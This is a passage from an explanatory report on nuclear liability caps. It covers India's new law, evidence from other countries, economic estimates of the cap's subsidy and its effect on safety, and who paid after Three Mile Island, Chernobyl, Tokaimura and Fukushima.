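American and French companies had planned large plants at Kovvada and Jaitapur in India, but construction did not begin. ThePrint (2025), an Indian news site, calls the recourse rule "a big stumbling block" for private companies. A possible bill of $170 million seems too small to stop projects worth many billions, but suppliers also worried about a clause that left other laws in force, because it might have let victims sue them directly for more. The price of the reactors and local opposition caused delays too,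 so liability was probably not the only obstacle.

Other construction continued, with India's state-owned nuclear company building reactors of its own design and Russia's state-owned Rosatom supplying more reactors at Kudankulam. Both companies had government backing, so they could accept a legal risk that a private supplier's shareholders might not.

A new Indian law that received the president's assent on 20 December 2025 replaces the 2010 Act and ends the government's monopoly on nuclear power, according to Sharma (2026) in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*. Under its liability rules, described in Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*, an operator can now recover its payments only if a contract expressly says so or if someone caused the damage on purpose, as under the Paris treaty. The rules also limit total compensation for one accident to SDR 300 million,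 though the government may specify another amount.

The law also changes the operator's cap. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) notes that the maximum has doubled to INR 30 billion. That figure applies only to reactors with a heat output above 3,600 megawatts. The old limit of INR 15 billion covered every reactor above 10 megawatts, so the cap has fallen for many smaller reactors. Under the bill's scale, as Mondaq reports it, a reactor of 1,000 megawatts now has a cap of INR 7.5 billion, half the old amount, and one of 100 megawatts has a cap of INR 1 billion, or about $11 million.

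The government pays the difference between these caps and SDR 300 million (about $420 million). Victims of an accident at one of the smallest reactors would have the same total available as before, but taxpayers would provide about 97% of it. That total is less than Union Carbide paid in 1989, even without adjusting for inflation, and would cover about 8% of the loss from a $5 billion accident.

### Could nuclear industries have existed without a cap?

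Japan provides the best evidence that a nuclear industry can develop without a liability cap. Its liability law dates from 1961, the year work began on its first commercial reactor, at Tokai. Private electricity companies therefore built almost the entire fleet knowing that their liability had no legal limit.

Germany and Switzerland have no liability cap today, but they do not show that companies would have built nuclear plants without one, because both countries had caps when work began on their reactors. Germany capped liability until 1985, three years after work began on its last three power reactors. Switzerland removed its limit at the start of 1984, when its fifth and last reactor was almost ready to start up. Finland and Sweden also kept their caps until work had begun on all their present reactors. The four countries do show that existing plants can keep running after a cap is removed,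 which matters for the American debate about whether to keep one.

The new rules should also not be blamed for the lack of later construction in Germany and Switzerland. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned many voters against nuclear power, and the United States, which kept its cap throughout, had very few new projects in the same period.

Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but operators may expect the state to help them pay. Under the 1961 law, the government will give an operator the help it needs if the damage exceeds its financial security, subject to parliament's approval. Lenders could reasonably expect the state to rescue a large electricity company rather than let it fail, as it did after Fukushima. An operator that expects a rescue has, in effect, a cap of uncertain size on its own losses, but its victims can still claim the full amount from it, even if parliament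 refuses to help. American law instead limits what the company owes and leaves Congress to consider helping victims whose losses exceed that limit.

Several other countries are poor tests of whether private investors need a liability cap, because the state owns the nuclear operators. Russia lists its operators' liability as unlimited, but a state corporation runs the reactors, so the government itself would be paying any claims. France caps liability at €700 million, but the state owns the company that runs its reactors. The French cap mainly determines whether victims or taxpayers bear a loss, and it can hardly have been needed to persuade private investors.

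Caps also vary too much between countries for any particular figure to be essential. Canadian operators are liable for up to C$1 billion, and British operators will soon be liable for up to €1.2 billion. When the Paris minimum rose to €700 million in 2022, operators in countries with lower limits had to accept much more liability, and their reactors kept running. An industry might still need some limit, but these increases are a reason to doubt companies' claims that their present limit is the highest they could bear.

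The industry's success is harder to separate from suppliers' protection than from a cap on liability. Japan, Germany and Switzerland all channelled liability to the operator, so the companies that designed and equipped their reactors faced little risk of a ruinous claim. India capped the operator's liability but left suppliers exposed to claims, and private foreign suppliers stayed away. This evidence, like the testimony of American parts makers in the 1970s, supports channelling much more than it supports a cap. No country has yet tested whether private companies would build a fleet of reactors without channelling or a cap.

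## Economic studies: how large the subsidy is and whether it weakens safety

Economists' estimates of what a cap is worth to the companies it protects range from less than 10,000 Swiss francs a year to €19.5 billion for a single reactor. Much of the disagreement is about the chance of a very large accident and the damage it would do, neither of which anyone has measured. The rest arises because some of the studies price different things.

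### The value of a cap in an average year

In an average year, the value of a cap to the industry is

subsidy = p × U

where p is the yearly chance that a reactor has an accident exceeding the cap, and U is the average loss above the cap when that happens. In the earlier $100 billion accident, U is $83.7 billion. If p is 1 in 100,000, the subsidy is about $0.84 million a year. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so this comes to roughly $0.11 per megawatt-hour. If p is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is ten times as large.

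Experience cannot settle which chance is right. A fleet of 94 reactors would have a 96% chance of running for 40 years without such an accident if the yearly chance per reactor is 1 in 100,000, and still a 69% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. The size of the loss matters just as much. A $200 billion accident would leave $183.7 billion uncovered, more than twice as much as a $100 billion one, because the fund does not grow with the damage.

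Shavell (1980) explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* why economists care about the size of the subsidy. If taxi firms must pay for the pedestrians they injure, fares rise to cover the average cost of those injuries, and people take fewer rides. If the pedestrians bear the cost, fares are too low and there are too many taxis on the road. A cap on nuclear liability likewise makes electricity too cheap and encourages companies to build too many plants. But a subsidy of 11 cents on a megawatt-hour that sells for $50 would have little effect on how many plants they build.

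Some defenders deny that the cap is a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's conclusion that the Act had provided "no direct subsidy". The Treasury has never had to pay for a loss above the cap. But as the economist Anthony Heyes replied to a similar argument in the policy magazine Regulation (2002), if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Under the American Act, people living near the plants provide most of this benefit, because they bear a risk that nobody pays them to bear.

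### Reading the risk from insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated accident probabilities partly from insurance premiums, which reflect how often insurers expect to pay. They used the premium for the first $160 million of cover to estimate the probability of smaller accidents, and an NRC estimate for the worst accidents. They then fitted a log-logistic curve to the two figures. This curve assigns a probability to every size of loss and declines slowly for very large losses. They weighted each loss above the cap by its probability and added up the results, which gave a subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million cap and $22 million after the 1988 amendments.

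Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a short comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid nothing for accidents causing more than $160 million of damage, but insurers in fact covered the first $160 million of damage from an accident of any size. Part of the premium therefore paid for large accidents, so the same premium implied fewer accidents overall. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) gave the corrected subsidy as $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after them.

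Even the corrected figures depend on losses far outside anyone's experience. The NRC estimated a 0.8-in-a-million chance per year of an accident costing $10 billion or more. For the subsidy to be $2.3 million a year, such accidents would have to cost roughly $2 trillion to $3 trillion on average. Nobody had estimated losses of that size, which came instead from the shape of the curve.

The method gave stranger results for Canada, where the cap was then C$75 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes used the premium for one reactor at Darlington, Ontario, and tried ten combinations of worst-case damage and probability. Their estimates of the subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. For a C$10 billion accident with a one-in-a-million chance, a tenfold increase in probability raised the subsidy by only 11%, while a tenfold increase in damage raised it elevenfold. Under the formula above,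 the two changes should have similar effects.

The likely explanation is that the curve applied the rate for the first C$75 million to almost every dollar of damage. After expenses, the insurer received C$87,500 a year for that cover, or about 0.12% of the amount insured. At the same rate, C$10 billion of cover would cost C$11.7 million a year, close to the calculated average yearly damage of C$10.4 million to C$11.5 million. That rate would be right only if a C$10 billion accident were about as likely as a C$75 million one.

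Current American premiums pose the same difficulty. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. At that rate, cover for the missing $83.7 billion would cost $184 million a year, about 220 times the average loss if the chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000. Insurers would surely charge less per dollar for rarer losses, but the premium for the first $500 million does not show how much less.

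Heyes came to distrust the method, and in his Regulation article he called both academic estimates, including his own, unreliable at best. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought no one there knew them, a situation he called "symmetric ignorance".

Heyes's doubts about the method are more useful than his own guess that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is hard to believe, since it would amount to about $2.4 billion a year for a one-gigawatt reactor. To justify that figure, each reactor would need to have an accident with $83.7 billion in uncovered damage every 35 years on average. Heyes also gave his earlier estimate of $2.3 million a year as 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it is only about 0.03 cents.

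### Starting from engineers' estimates

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy from accident risks rather than premiums. It took the odds of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It assumed a liability of $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. The office concluded that the cap, then about $10 billion, was worth around $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. If the true figure were ten times as high, paying for full cover would raise that cost by about 1%.

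The Office warned readers not to treat the figure as precise, and its published explanation accounts for only a small part of it. The Office expected an accident causing about $500 billion in damage three times in every 100 million years, which adds only $15,000 a year to the average loss. Smaller, more frequent accidents may account for the other $585,000, though the industry's $10 billion would cover at least part of their damage.

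The Swiss business federation economiesuisse commissioned the newest and lowest estimate from Hato Schmeiser, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. According to economiesuisse's *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026), premiums covering the full risk of a new Swiss reactor would be 0.000009 to 0.00009 centimes per kilowatt-hour. At the upper figure, the premium for a one-gigawatt reactor would be about 7,100 francs a year. If that premium equalled the average annual loss, and an accident caused 100 billion francs in damage, it would imply one accident in 14 million years of operation.

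Those odds come from experts who assessed new designs and believe they are a hundred times less likely to have a severe release than Switzerland's existing plants were when built. The designs may well be much safer, but no operating record could confirm odds like these. More importantly for victims, economiesuisse also reports that the study does not guarantee that insurers or investors would provide very large amounts of cover, even at a premium that fully reflected the risk.

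Switzerland already charges its reactor operators for some of the risk that the state takes on. Schmeiser and Gatzert worked out how to set this federal premium for losses between CHF 1 billion and CHF 1.8 billion and for risks that private insurers exclude. *Neue Bemessungsgrundlage für die Bundesprämie* (2025), a report for the Swiss energy office (Bundesamt für Energie), presents a new basis for the premium, using experts' judgments and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very rare events. If the premium is high enough, taxpayers no longer subsidize the cover they provide, but the premium does not help victims whose losses exceed that cover.

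### The German study and the price of a full fund

*Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011) gives the highest figures. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study from an insurance research group in Leipzig, which finished it three weeks after the Fukushima accident began. The group estimated that a nuclear disaster would require cover of €6,090 billion. Providing that amount over 100 years would cost each plant €19.5 billion a year. German nuclear electricity would have to cost €0.139 to €2.36 more per kilowatt-hour, or €3.96 to €67.30 more if the plants had only ten years to provide the cover.

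These premiums differ from ordinary ones because they are set to save the whole sum by a fixed date, however unlikely the accident is. A plant that put aside €19.5 billion a year at 2% interest would have €6,090 billion after 100 years. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100,000 a year, the average loss would be €61 million a year, about 1/320 of the annual payment. The upper price in each range is 17 times the lower one, and Germany had 17 reactors at the time, so the lower price seems to be for one fund shared by all the reactors and the upper price for a separate fund for each.

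Günther and colleagues had stronger support for their conclusion that the available money would cover only a small part of a disaster. German operators had to provide €2.5 billion, which would cover only 2.5% of the damage even if the damage were €100 billion instead of €6,090 billion. According to pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* (2011), the group also concluded that nuclear disasters are "not insurable" in practice. Schmeiser reached nearly the opposite conclusion about new plants, largely because he asked whether the average loss was affordable, while Günther's Leipzig group asked whether anyone could have the full sum ready.

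The table lists the estimates in each study's own prices and currency. The American figures in the last column are based on an assumed one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time.

| Estimate | What it measures | Per reactor per year | Per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before the 1988 amendments | Value of the US cap | $60 million | $7.60 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the amendments | Value of the US cap | $22 million | $2.80 |
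| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, before the amendments | Value of the US cap, corrected | $13.3 million | $1.70 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after the amendments | Value of the US cap, corrected | $2.3 million | $0.29 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Value of the US cap in 2008 | $0.6 million | $0.08 |
| Günther and colleagues | Saving the full sum over 100 years | €19.5 billion | €139 to €2,360 |
| economiesuisse | Full-risk premium for a new Swiss reactor | CHF 700 to CHF 7,100 | CHF 0.00009 to CHF 0.0009 |

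The American estimates made since the 1998 correction suggest that the present cap lowers the price of nuclear electricity by well under 1%. They could all be wrong in the same direction, because they depend on official estimates of how rarely the worst accidents happen. If those accidents were 100 times as likely as the NRC believed, the Congressional Budget Office's figure would rise to $60 million a year.

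### A small average and a ruined household

The $100 billion accident leaves the family with the ruined house with $335,000 in uncovered losses. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, that averages $3.35 a year. But the family loses nothing in almost every year, and loses most of what it owns in the year of the accident.

The subsidy formula does not account for how the loss is spread. An uncovered loss of $83.7 billion could fall on 250,000 families at $335,000 each, or on all of the roughly 130 million American households at about $640 each. The formula gives a subsidy of 11 cents per megawatt-hour in both cases. Fletcher objected, as Judge McMillan did in the Duke Power case, that the loss falls on a few people who happen to live nearby. A low estimate of the subsidy does not answer that objection.

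Economists can partly account for this by including risk aversion, the amount beyond their average loss that people would pay to avoid ruin. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft put the cost of a nuclear plant's uninsured risk at several million euros a year without risk aversion and found that including it could make the cost dozens of times higher. It added that researchers still know very little about how risk-averse people are in such cases.

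A private insurer would also charge more because it must keep money ready to pay claims. Suppose all 94 operating American reactors shared one fund of $83.7 billion, and investors wanted an extra 3% a year for putting their money at risk. The fund would cost $2.5 billion a year, or about $27 million per reactor. That is 32 times the average yearly loss per reactor if the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year. A government can promise the same cover without setting the money aside.

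The cost of holding capital may also explain why companies call the cap essential even though it seems to be worth little. Heyes took the industry's lobbying as a sign that it believed the subsidy was large. But as the parts makers suggested in their testimony, a small chance of ruin can matter more to a company than an average cost of a few cents. Households near a plant also face a small chance of ruin, and they have far fewer ways to spread the risk.

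Defenders can also argue that nuclear power's competitors impose uncompensated harm. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 study that put the external cost of an Ontario coal plant with pollution controls at 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, and of gas plants at 1.2 to 1.4 cents. Most of their own estimates for nuclear accidents were below 1 cent. If coal companies do not pay for their pollution, ending only the nuclear subsidy could push buyers towards dirtier electricity. That may justify some support for nuclear power, but a cap is an odd way to provide it because accident victims pay for it.

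### How much care a capped operator will take

A cap can weaken safety even when it hardly affects the price of electricity, because a company deciding whether to buy a safety device compares the device's cost with its own possible loss. In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof company, an accident causes a total loss L and has probability p(x) when the company spends x dollars on care. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by just one dollar, which happens when −p′(x)L = 1. A company that can lose no more than k stops when −p′(x)k = 1, so it spends too little on care if k is less than L.

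A reactor operator also stands to lose its plant. Suppose the plant is worth $5 billion, the operator has another $5 billion in assets, and the accident would cause $100 billion of damage outside the plant. The chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new safety system would halve it. Counting everyone's losses, the system would save an average of $5.25 million a year. The operator's own saving depends on the law:

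| Liability arrangement | Operator's average yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Present American Act | $283,000 |
| No cap and no insurance | $500,000 |
| $16.3 billion cap, with private insurance for the full amount priced according to the plant's risk | $1,065,000 |
| No cap, and enough assets to pay for everything | $5,250,000 |

Under the present Act, the operator saves $250,000 by protecting the plant itself and about $8,000 on its own retrospective premium. It also saves up to $25,000 on insurance if the insurer notices the new system and lowers the premium. If the system cost $400,000 a year, the capped operator would reject it, but an uncapped, uninsured operator would buy it. Neither would buy it at $1 million a year, though it would still be well worth having.

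An operator with compulsory insurance would buy the system even at $1 million, despite having a cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which applies the nuclear precedent to AI, makes the general argument. If the cap is well above what the company could pay, and the law requires it to insure up to the cap, more money is at stake than under unlimited liability. The company pays for the risk every year through its premium and does not have to imagine a disaster that may never come.

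The argument is sound, but the American scheme only partly meets its conditions. The $16.3 billion cap is above what many operators could pay, yet most of the money comes from retrospective premiums, which do not depend on how safe a reactor is. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, claims that this pooling gives operators no incentive to consider the financial cost of hazards specific to their own plants. The post is right that an operator in an earthquake zone pays no more into the pool than others do, but it overstates the effect, since that operator could still lose its plant.

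Heyes and Liston-Heyes also observe that the operator has the least reason to contain an accident once the damage has passed the cap. By then the plant may be a total loss too. Equipment that would keep a $20 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion one could save the public $80 billion but save the operator almost nothing.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can bring its own moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) weighs this against insurers' efforts to reduce losses by inspecting customers, adjusting premiums and refusing cover. Insurance makes an activity safer only if those efforts have the larger effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though he also describes cases where insurers failed to reduce risk.

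Trout, citing a 2022 dissertation by J. E. Gudgel, reports that American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. There have been too few accidents to set premiums from past claims, so nuclear insurers model how an accident could happen. Trout considers American Nuclear Insurers' monopoly an advantage for safety, because customers cannot leave for a less demanding insurer and no competitor can copy its research for free. However, customers also cannot leave if it overcharges them or inspects badly.

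Insurers elsewhere set similar conditions. National nuclear insurance pools reinsure one another, and Reitsma (2012), in a talk, listed technically acceptable plants and adequate technical supervision among the main requirements for this. A pool can therefore refuse to share the risk of a badly run plant. But the supervision requirement suggests that insurers depend on regulators as well as supplementing their work.

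American Nuclear Insurers also has a limited incentive, because it can lose no more than $500 million at a site. It has good reason to prevent a release of radiation but no financial reason to keep a $1 billion accident from growing to $100 billion. The same measures will often do both, but when they do not, neither the insurer nor the operator has much money at stake.

### Reactor owners as one another's inspectors

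The industry pool gives reactor owners a reason to watch each other. If each of the 94 operating reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very large accident each year, a company with one reactor would owe an average of $156,000 a year in retrospective premiums. Accidents at other companies' reactors account for 99% of that. An accident anywhere could also turn voters and regulators against every plant, which might cost the owners far more.

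After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join the Institute. According to Trout, writers on the Institute have found it very effective. He cites a 1996 book by Joseph Rees, which describes a utility that had ignored the Institute's warnings. The Institute took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

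The case shows that peer review can change who runs a plant, which few insurance inspectors could do, but it does not show that the liability system was responsible. Trout attributes the Institute's success to other conditions, including peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. The owners had shared liability since the 1975 amendments but set up the Institute only after Three Mile Island, so shared liability alone was evidently not enough.

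### Why nobody has measured the cap's effect on safety

The NRC licenses every American reactor, writes its safety rules and inspects it, so an operator that wanted to spend less on safety because of the cap might not be allowed to. Heyes accepted in his *Regulation* article that such regulation can partly replace liability, though he doubted that regulators could remove every opportunity to cut corners.

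Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave evidence in the 1990s when the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's cap in court. He concluded that the cap made accidents more likely. He cited an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, which ran the province's reactors. In his view, the memo showed that the company had some discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending. When a lawyer pressed him, he said he could not tell whether the risk was 13% or 35% higher, and he doubted that anyone could.

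No fleet has run long enough for its accident record to reveal a difference of that size. If each reactor's yearly chance of a very large accident is 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 94 reactors will have one about every 106 years on average. If the chance is 35% higher, the average interval falls to about 79 years.

Comparing American plants would not help much either, because every large reactor has the same cap, regulator and peer inspectors. The removal of the Swiss and German caps is hard to use as a test, because the Chernobyl accident followed soon afterwards and any later improvement in safety could have been a response to it. Engineers' estimates of accident risk describe plants as they operate under existing law and regulation, so they cannot show how the same plants would have been run without a cap.

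The Supreme Court assumed in 1978 that the cap did not weaken safety, whereas McMillan had thought it would tend to do so. Economic theory supports McMillan's view, but no study has shown how large the effect is. Heyes suggested that a government that wants to help the industry should give it cash and leave its liability intact, to preserve its incentive to be careful. But cash would not remove the small chance of ruin that worries suppliers and lenders, and a company with too few assets to pay damages would still be judgment-proof.

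## Accidents: what was paid and who paid it

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the plant's liability insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the cover they had sold. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to the state. A smaller accident happened in 1999 at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. The 2011 accident at Fukushima has led to almost ¥12 trillion in compensation so far, nearly 100 times the sum that Japanese law had required the operator to keep ready. Of these four accidents, only Three Mile Island happened under a liability cap, and the payments never came close to the limit.

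### Three Mile Island, 1979

At the time of the accident, the Price-Anderson Act required $140 million of insurance for the plant and capped payments from all sources at $560 million. Insurers had paid only 28 claims in the Act's first 22 years, worth about $1.45 million in total and all connected with workers or contractors, according to a chapter by M. X. Mitchell in *Nuclear Compensation* (Miyazaki, 2021).

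On March 28, a cooling pump stopped at the plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, cooling water escaped, and about half the core melted. The containment vessel held, so little got out except short-lived radioactive gas. Federal agencies later estimated that nobody outside the plant received more than 100 millirem of radiation, about as much as most Americans receive from natural sources in a year. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Estimates of how many people left range from 144,000 to nearly 200,000.

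The insurers paid the evacuees quickly, opening a local office on March 31 and advancing money to 2,400 people by April 2, according to the American Nuclear Society. These emergency payments for living expenses and lost wages came to about $1.3 million. To settle lawsuits, the insurers agreed in 1981 to pay $20 million for the economic losses of residents and businesses within 25 miles and $5 million for a public health fund. In 1985 they settled further lawsuits by paying about $14.25 million to some 280 people who claimed physical injury or emotional distress. One five-year-old child received $1,095,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. The insurers said they settled to avoid legal costs and did not accept that the claims were valid.

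Legal expenses accounted for $29 million (41%) of the $71 million, according to the law firm presentation *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (Winston & Strawn, 2013). Mitchell's chapter identifies these expenses as the cost of defending the claims, so claimants and health studies received only about $42 million.

About 2,000 other people who blamed the accident for their illnesses received nothing. The NRC had decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator kept all its legal defences. In 1988 Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over the cases, and in 1995 a federal court ruled that each claimant had to show exposure to at least 10 rem, 100 times the highest dose in the official estimate. The claimants' experts argued that the doses had been higher, partly from studies of local plants and animals, but the court excluded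 most of their evidence as late or unreliable and dismissed the claims without a trial. The litigation ended in 2003, according to the NRC.

If the official dose estimate was even roughly right, the accident cannot have caused most of these illnesses. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, makes the same point and cites decades of research that found no damage to local people's health. But the evidence about doses was thin. Only 20 dosimeters stood outside the plant, too far apart to trace the gas, and some of the plant's own monitors failed. The operator could rely on government studies, while the claimants' side had to pay for its own. The claimants' lawyers also kept missing deadlines. Unlimited liability would not have helped these claimants, because they lost for lack of proof while there was still money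 to pay them.

The $71 million in liability claims was 13% of the cap, and the plant's own insurance covered all of it, so no reactor owner had to pay a retrospective premium. The clean-up alone cost about $975 million, nearly 14 times as much. Property insurers paid $300 million of that and electricity customers about $125 million. Shareholders paid much of the rest, and the federal government, two states and Japan also contributed. A year before the accident, the Supreme Court had assumed that the utility would probably suffer the largest damages. These figures fit that assumption, but only for an accident in which the containment held.

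### Chernobyl, 1986

The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna treaty and had no special law on nuclear liability. The state owned its reactors, so there was no private operator to sue and no insurer to pay claims. On April 26, 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl. Unlike the reactor at Three Mile Island, it had no containment. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and fallout spread across much of Europe.

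Soviet victims relied on what Miyazaki's book calls a system of entitlements. The government decided who qualified for housing, benefits and medical care, and Ukraine, Belarus and Russia inherited the obligation to provide them after 1991. A family's compensation therefore depended on the state's budget and rules, not on a court's assessment of the family's losses.

Victims abroad had no such entitlements. The Soviet Union did not compensate western European farmers who could not sell milk, vegetables or livestock contaminated by the Chernobyl accident. Some governments paid their own farmers, so taxpayers who had gained nothing from the reactor bore part of the cost of its failure. Elsewhere, farmers bore the loss themselves. Some of these countries had no nuclear power stations, so they could not have imposed a similar risk on the Soviet Union.

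If the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna treaty, foreign victims would have had the right to claim in a Soviet court, though perhaps not to much money. The treaty set a gold-based minimum for the operator's liability, worth roughly $50 million in 1986. Two years after the accident, governments agreed on a protocol linking the Paris and Vienna treaties, but it did not help people already harmed by Chernobyl. A Soviet liability cap would only have determined how much of the loss the state could leave with the victims, since there were no private investors to protect.

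### Tokaimura, 1999

The Tokaimura accident was the first to which Japan applied its 1961 compensation law, according to the industry association JAIF. The law made JCO, the operator of a uranium processing plant in the village, liable without limit but required it to carry only ¥1 billion of insurance. On September 30, 1999, too much enriched uranium solution went into a tank at the plant and started a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction lasted about 19 hours, according to Tanaka's *Summary of the JCO Criticality Accident in Tokai-mura and a Dose Assessment* (2001).

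Three workers received very high doses of radiation, and two died. The authorities evacuated people within a few hundred metres and advised everyone within about 10 kilometres to stay indoors for about a day. Little contamination spread beyond the site, so most of the financial harm came from closed businesses and customers' fear of the area. Farmers, fishing businesses and hotels throughout the prefecture lost trade.

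More than 8,000 people and businesses claimed compensation. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission reports that about 7,000 claims qualified, for a total of about ¥15.4 billion. Insurance covered 6.5% of that, and JCO's owner, Sumitomo Metal Mining, covered the rest. Five days after the accident, Sumitomo had promised to pay compensation, according to the International Herald Tribune's *Japan raids nuclear sites as plant pledges payments* (1999). Japan's compensation law placed liability only on JCO, so the victims were lucky that the company had a wealthy parent willing to pay.

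Claimants also received money fairly quickly. In December 1999 JCO agreed to advance half of what people had claimed, and it completed the transfers before the end of the year. By March 2000 JCO and the claimants had agreed on about 85% of cases, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai fiasco to cost JCO 10 billion yen* (2000).

Claims for illness were less successful. Shoichi Oizumi had been working in his car parts factory, 120 metres from the JCO plant. Japan Press' *Criticality accident victim in Tokai Village sues JCO for damages* reports that he developed skin reactions, needed constant hospital treatment and had to close the factory after 30 years in business. JCO refused to compensate him, so he sued the company and its parent. As with the claimants at Three Mile Island, the dispute was over whether the accident had harmed him at all, and neither unlimited liability nor a rich defendant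 could settle that question.

The government then raised the required insurance for plants of this kind to ¥12 billion, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Japan raises nuclear accident insurance levels* reported. That amount would have covered 78% of the Tokaimura compensation, but the increase took effect three months after the accident.

### Fukushima, 2011

Under the same 1961 law, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had unlimited liability for accidents at its Fukushima Daiichi plant and had to provide ¥120 billion of financial security. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes or tsunamis, so the government sold TEPCO that cover. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012), the fee was ¥36 million a year, or 0.03% of the amount insured. At that rate, one site's fees would have taken more than 3,300 years to cover a single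 full claim. The government raised the fee to ¥240 million a year after the accident.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its cooling systems. Reactors melted down, explosions damaged the buildings, and more than 70,000 people had to leave their homes. The government also restricted fishing, farming and shipping.

TEPCO might have escaped liability, because Japanese law excuses an operator after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The government interpreted this exception as covering only events beyond anything in human experience. Larger earthquakes and higher tsunamis had happened elsewhere, so it treated TEPCO as liable. If the government had accepted the excuse, the law would have required it to take "necessary measures" to help victims, but they would have had no company to claim from.

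### The cost and the rescue of TEPCO

In November 2011 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2011) put the damage at about ¥5.5 trillion, including ¥964 billion of extra costs for dismantling the reactors. The compensation alone has since grown to more than twice that total. By April 25, 2025, TEPCO had paid ¥11.55 trillion, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025):

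| Recipients | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Businesses and other organizations, including decontamination and other costs | ¥7.41 trillion |
| Individuals, apart from losses due to voluntary evacuation | ¥3.54 trillion |
| Individuals, for losses due to voluntary evacuation | ¥0.45 trillion |
| Provisional payments | ¥0.16 trillion |

The total was due to pass ¥11.74 trillion by the end of September 2026, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The company expects to pay about ¥13.67 trillion eventually, according to a summary of its business plan by the investor information site Japan IR (2026). Compensation is only part of the accident's cost. Miyazaki's book cites a 2016 government estimate of more than $188 billion for all costs, and later estimates of $315 billion to $728 billion by a Japanese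 think tank.

No private company could have paid such sums as they fell due. In September 2011 the government set up what is now the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which it half owns, to supply the money. Kamata's presentation on compensation for the accident, *東日本大震災における原子力事故による損害賠償* (鎌田, 2024), outlines the arrangement. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which the corporation can cash. The corporation makes grants to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators then pay contributions to the corporation, which uses them to repay the treasury.

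By late August 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.56 trillion in grants and ¥189 billion under its indemnity agreements with the government. The indemnity was more than the ¥120 billion for one site, probably because the accident also forced people to evacuate from around a second TEPCO plant nearby. Together, the grants and indemnity roughly matched all the compensation TEPCO had paid, so the state initially provided almost all of the money.

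The state may recover much of the money, but taxpayers bear the cost of the delay and the risk that the contributions will fall short. The other utilities must contribute, although they did not cause the accident and had no duty to share its cost when it happened. They can pass some of their contributions on to their customers. Since 2020, electricity users have also paid towards the compensation through grid charges, even if their supplier owns no reactors.

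TEPCO's owners lost control of the company on July 31, 2012, when the corporation bought ¥1 trillion of preferred shares and became the controlling shareholder. This in effect nationalized TEPCO, though its shares remained on the Tokyo stock exchange.

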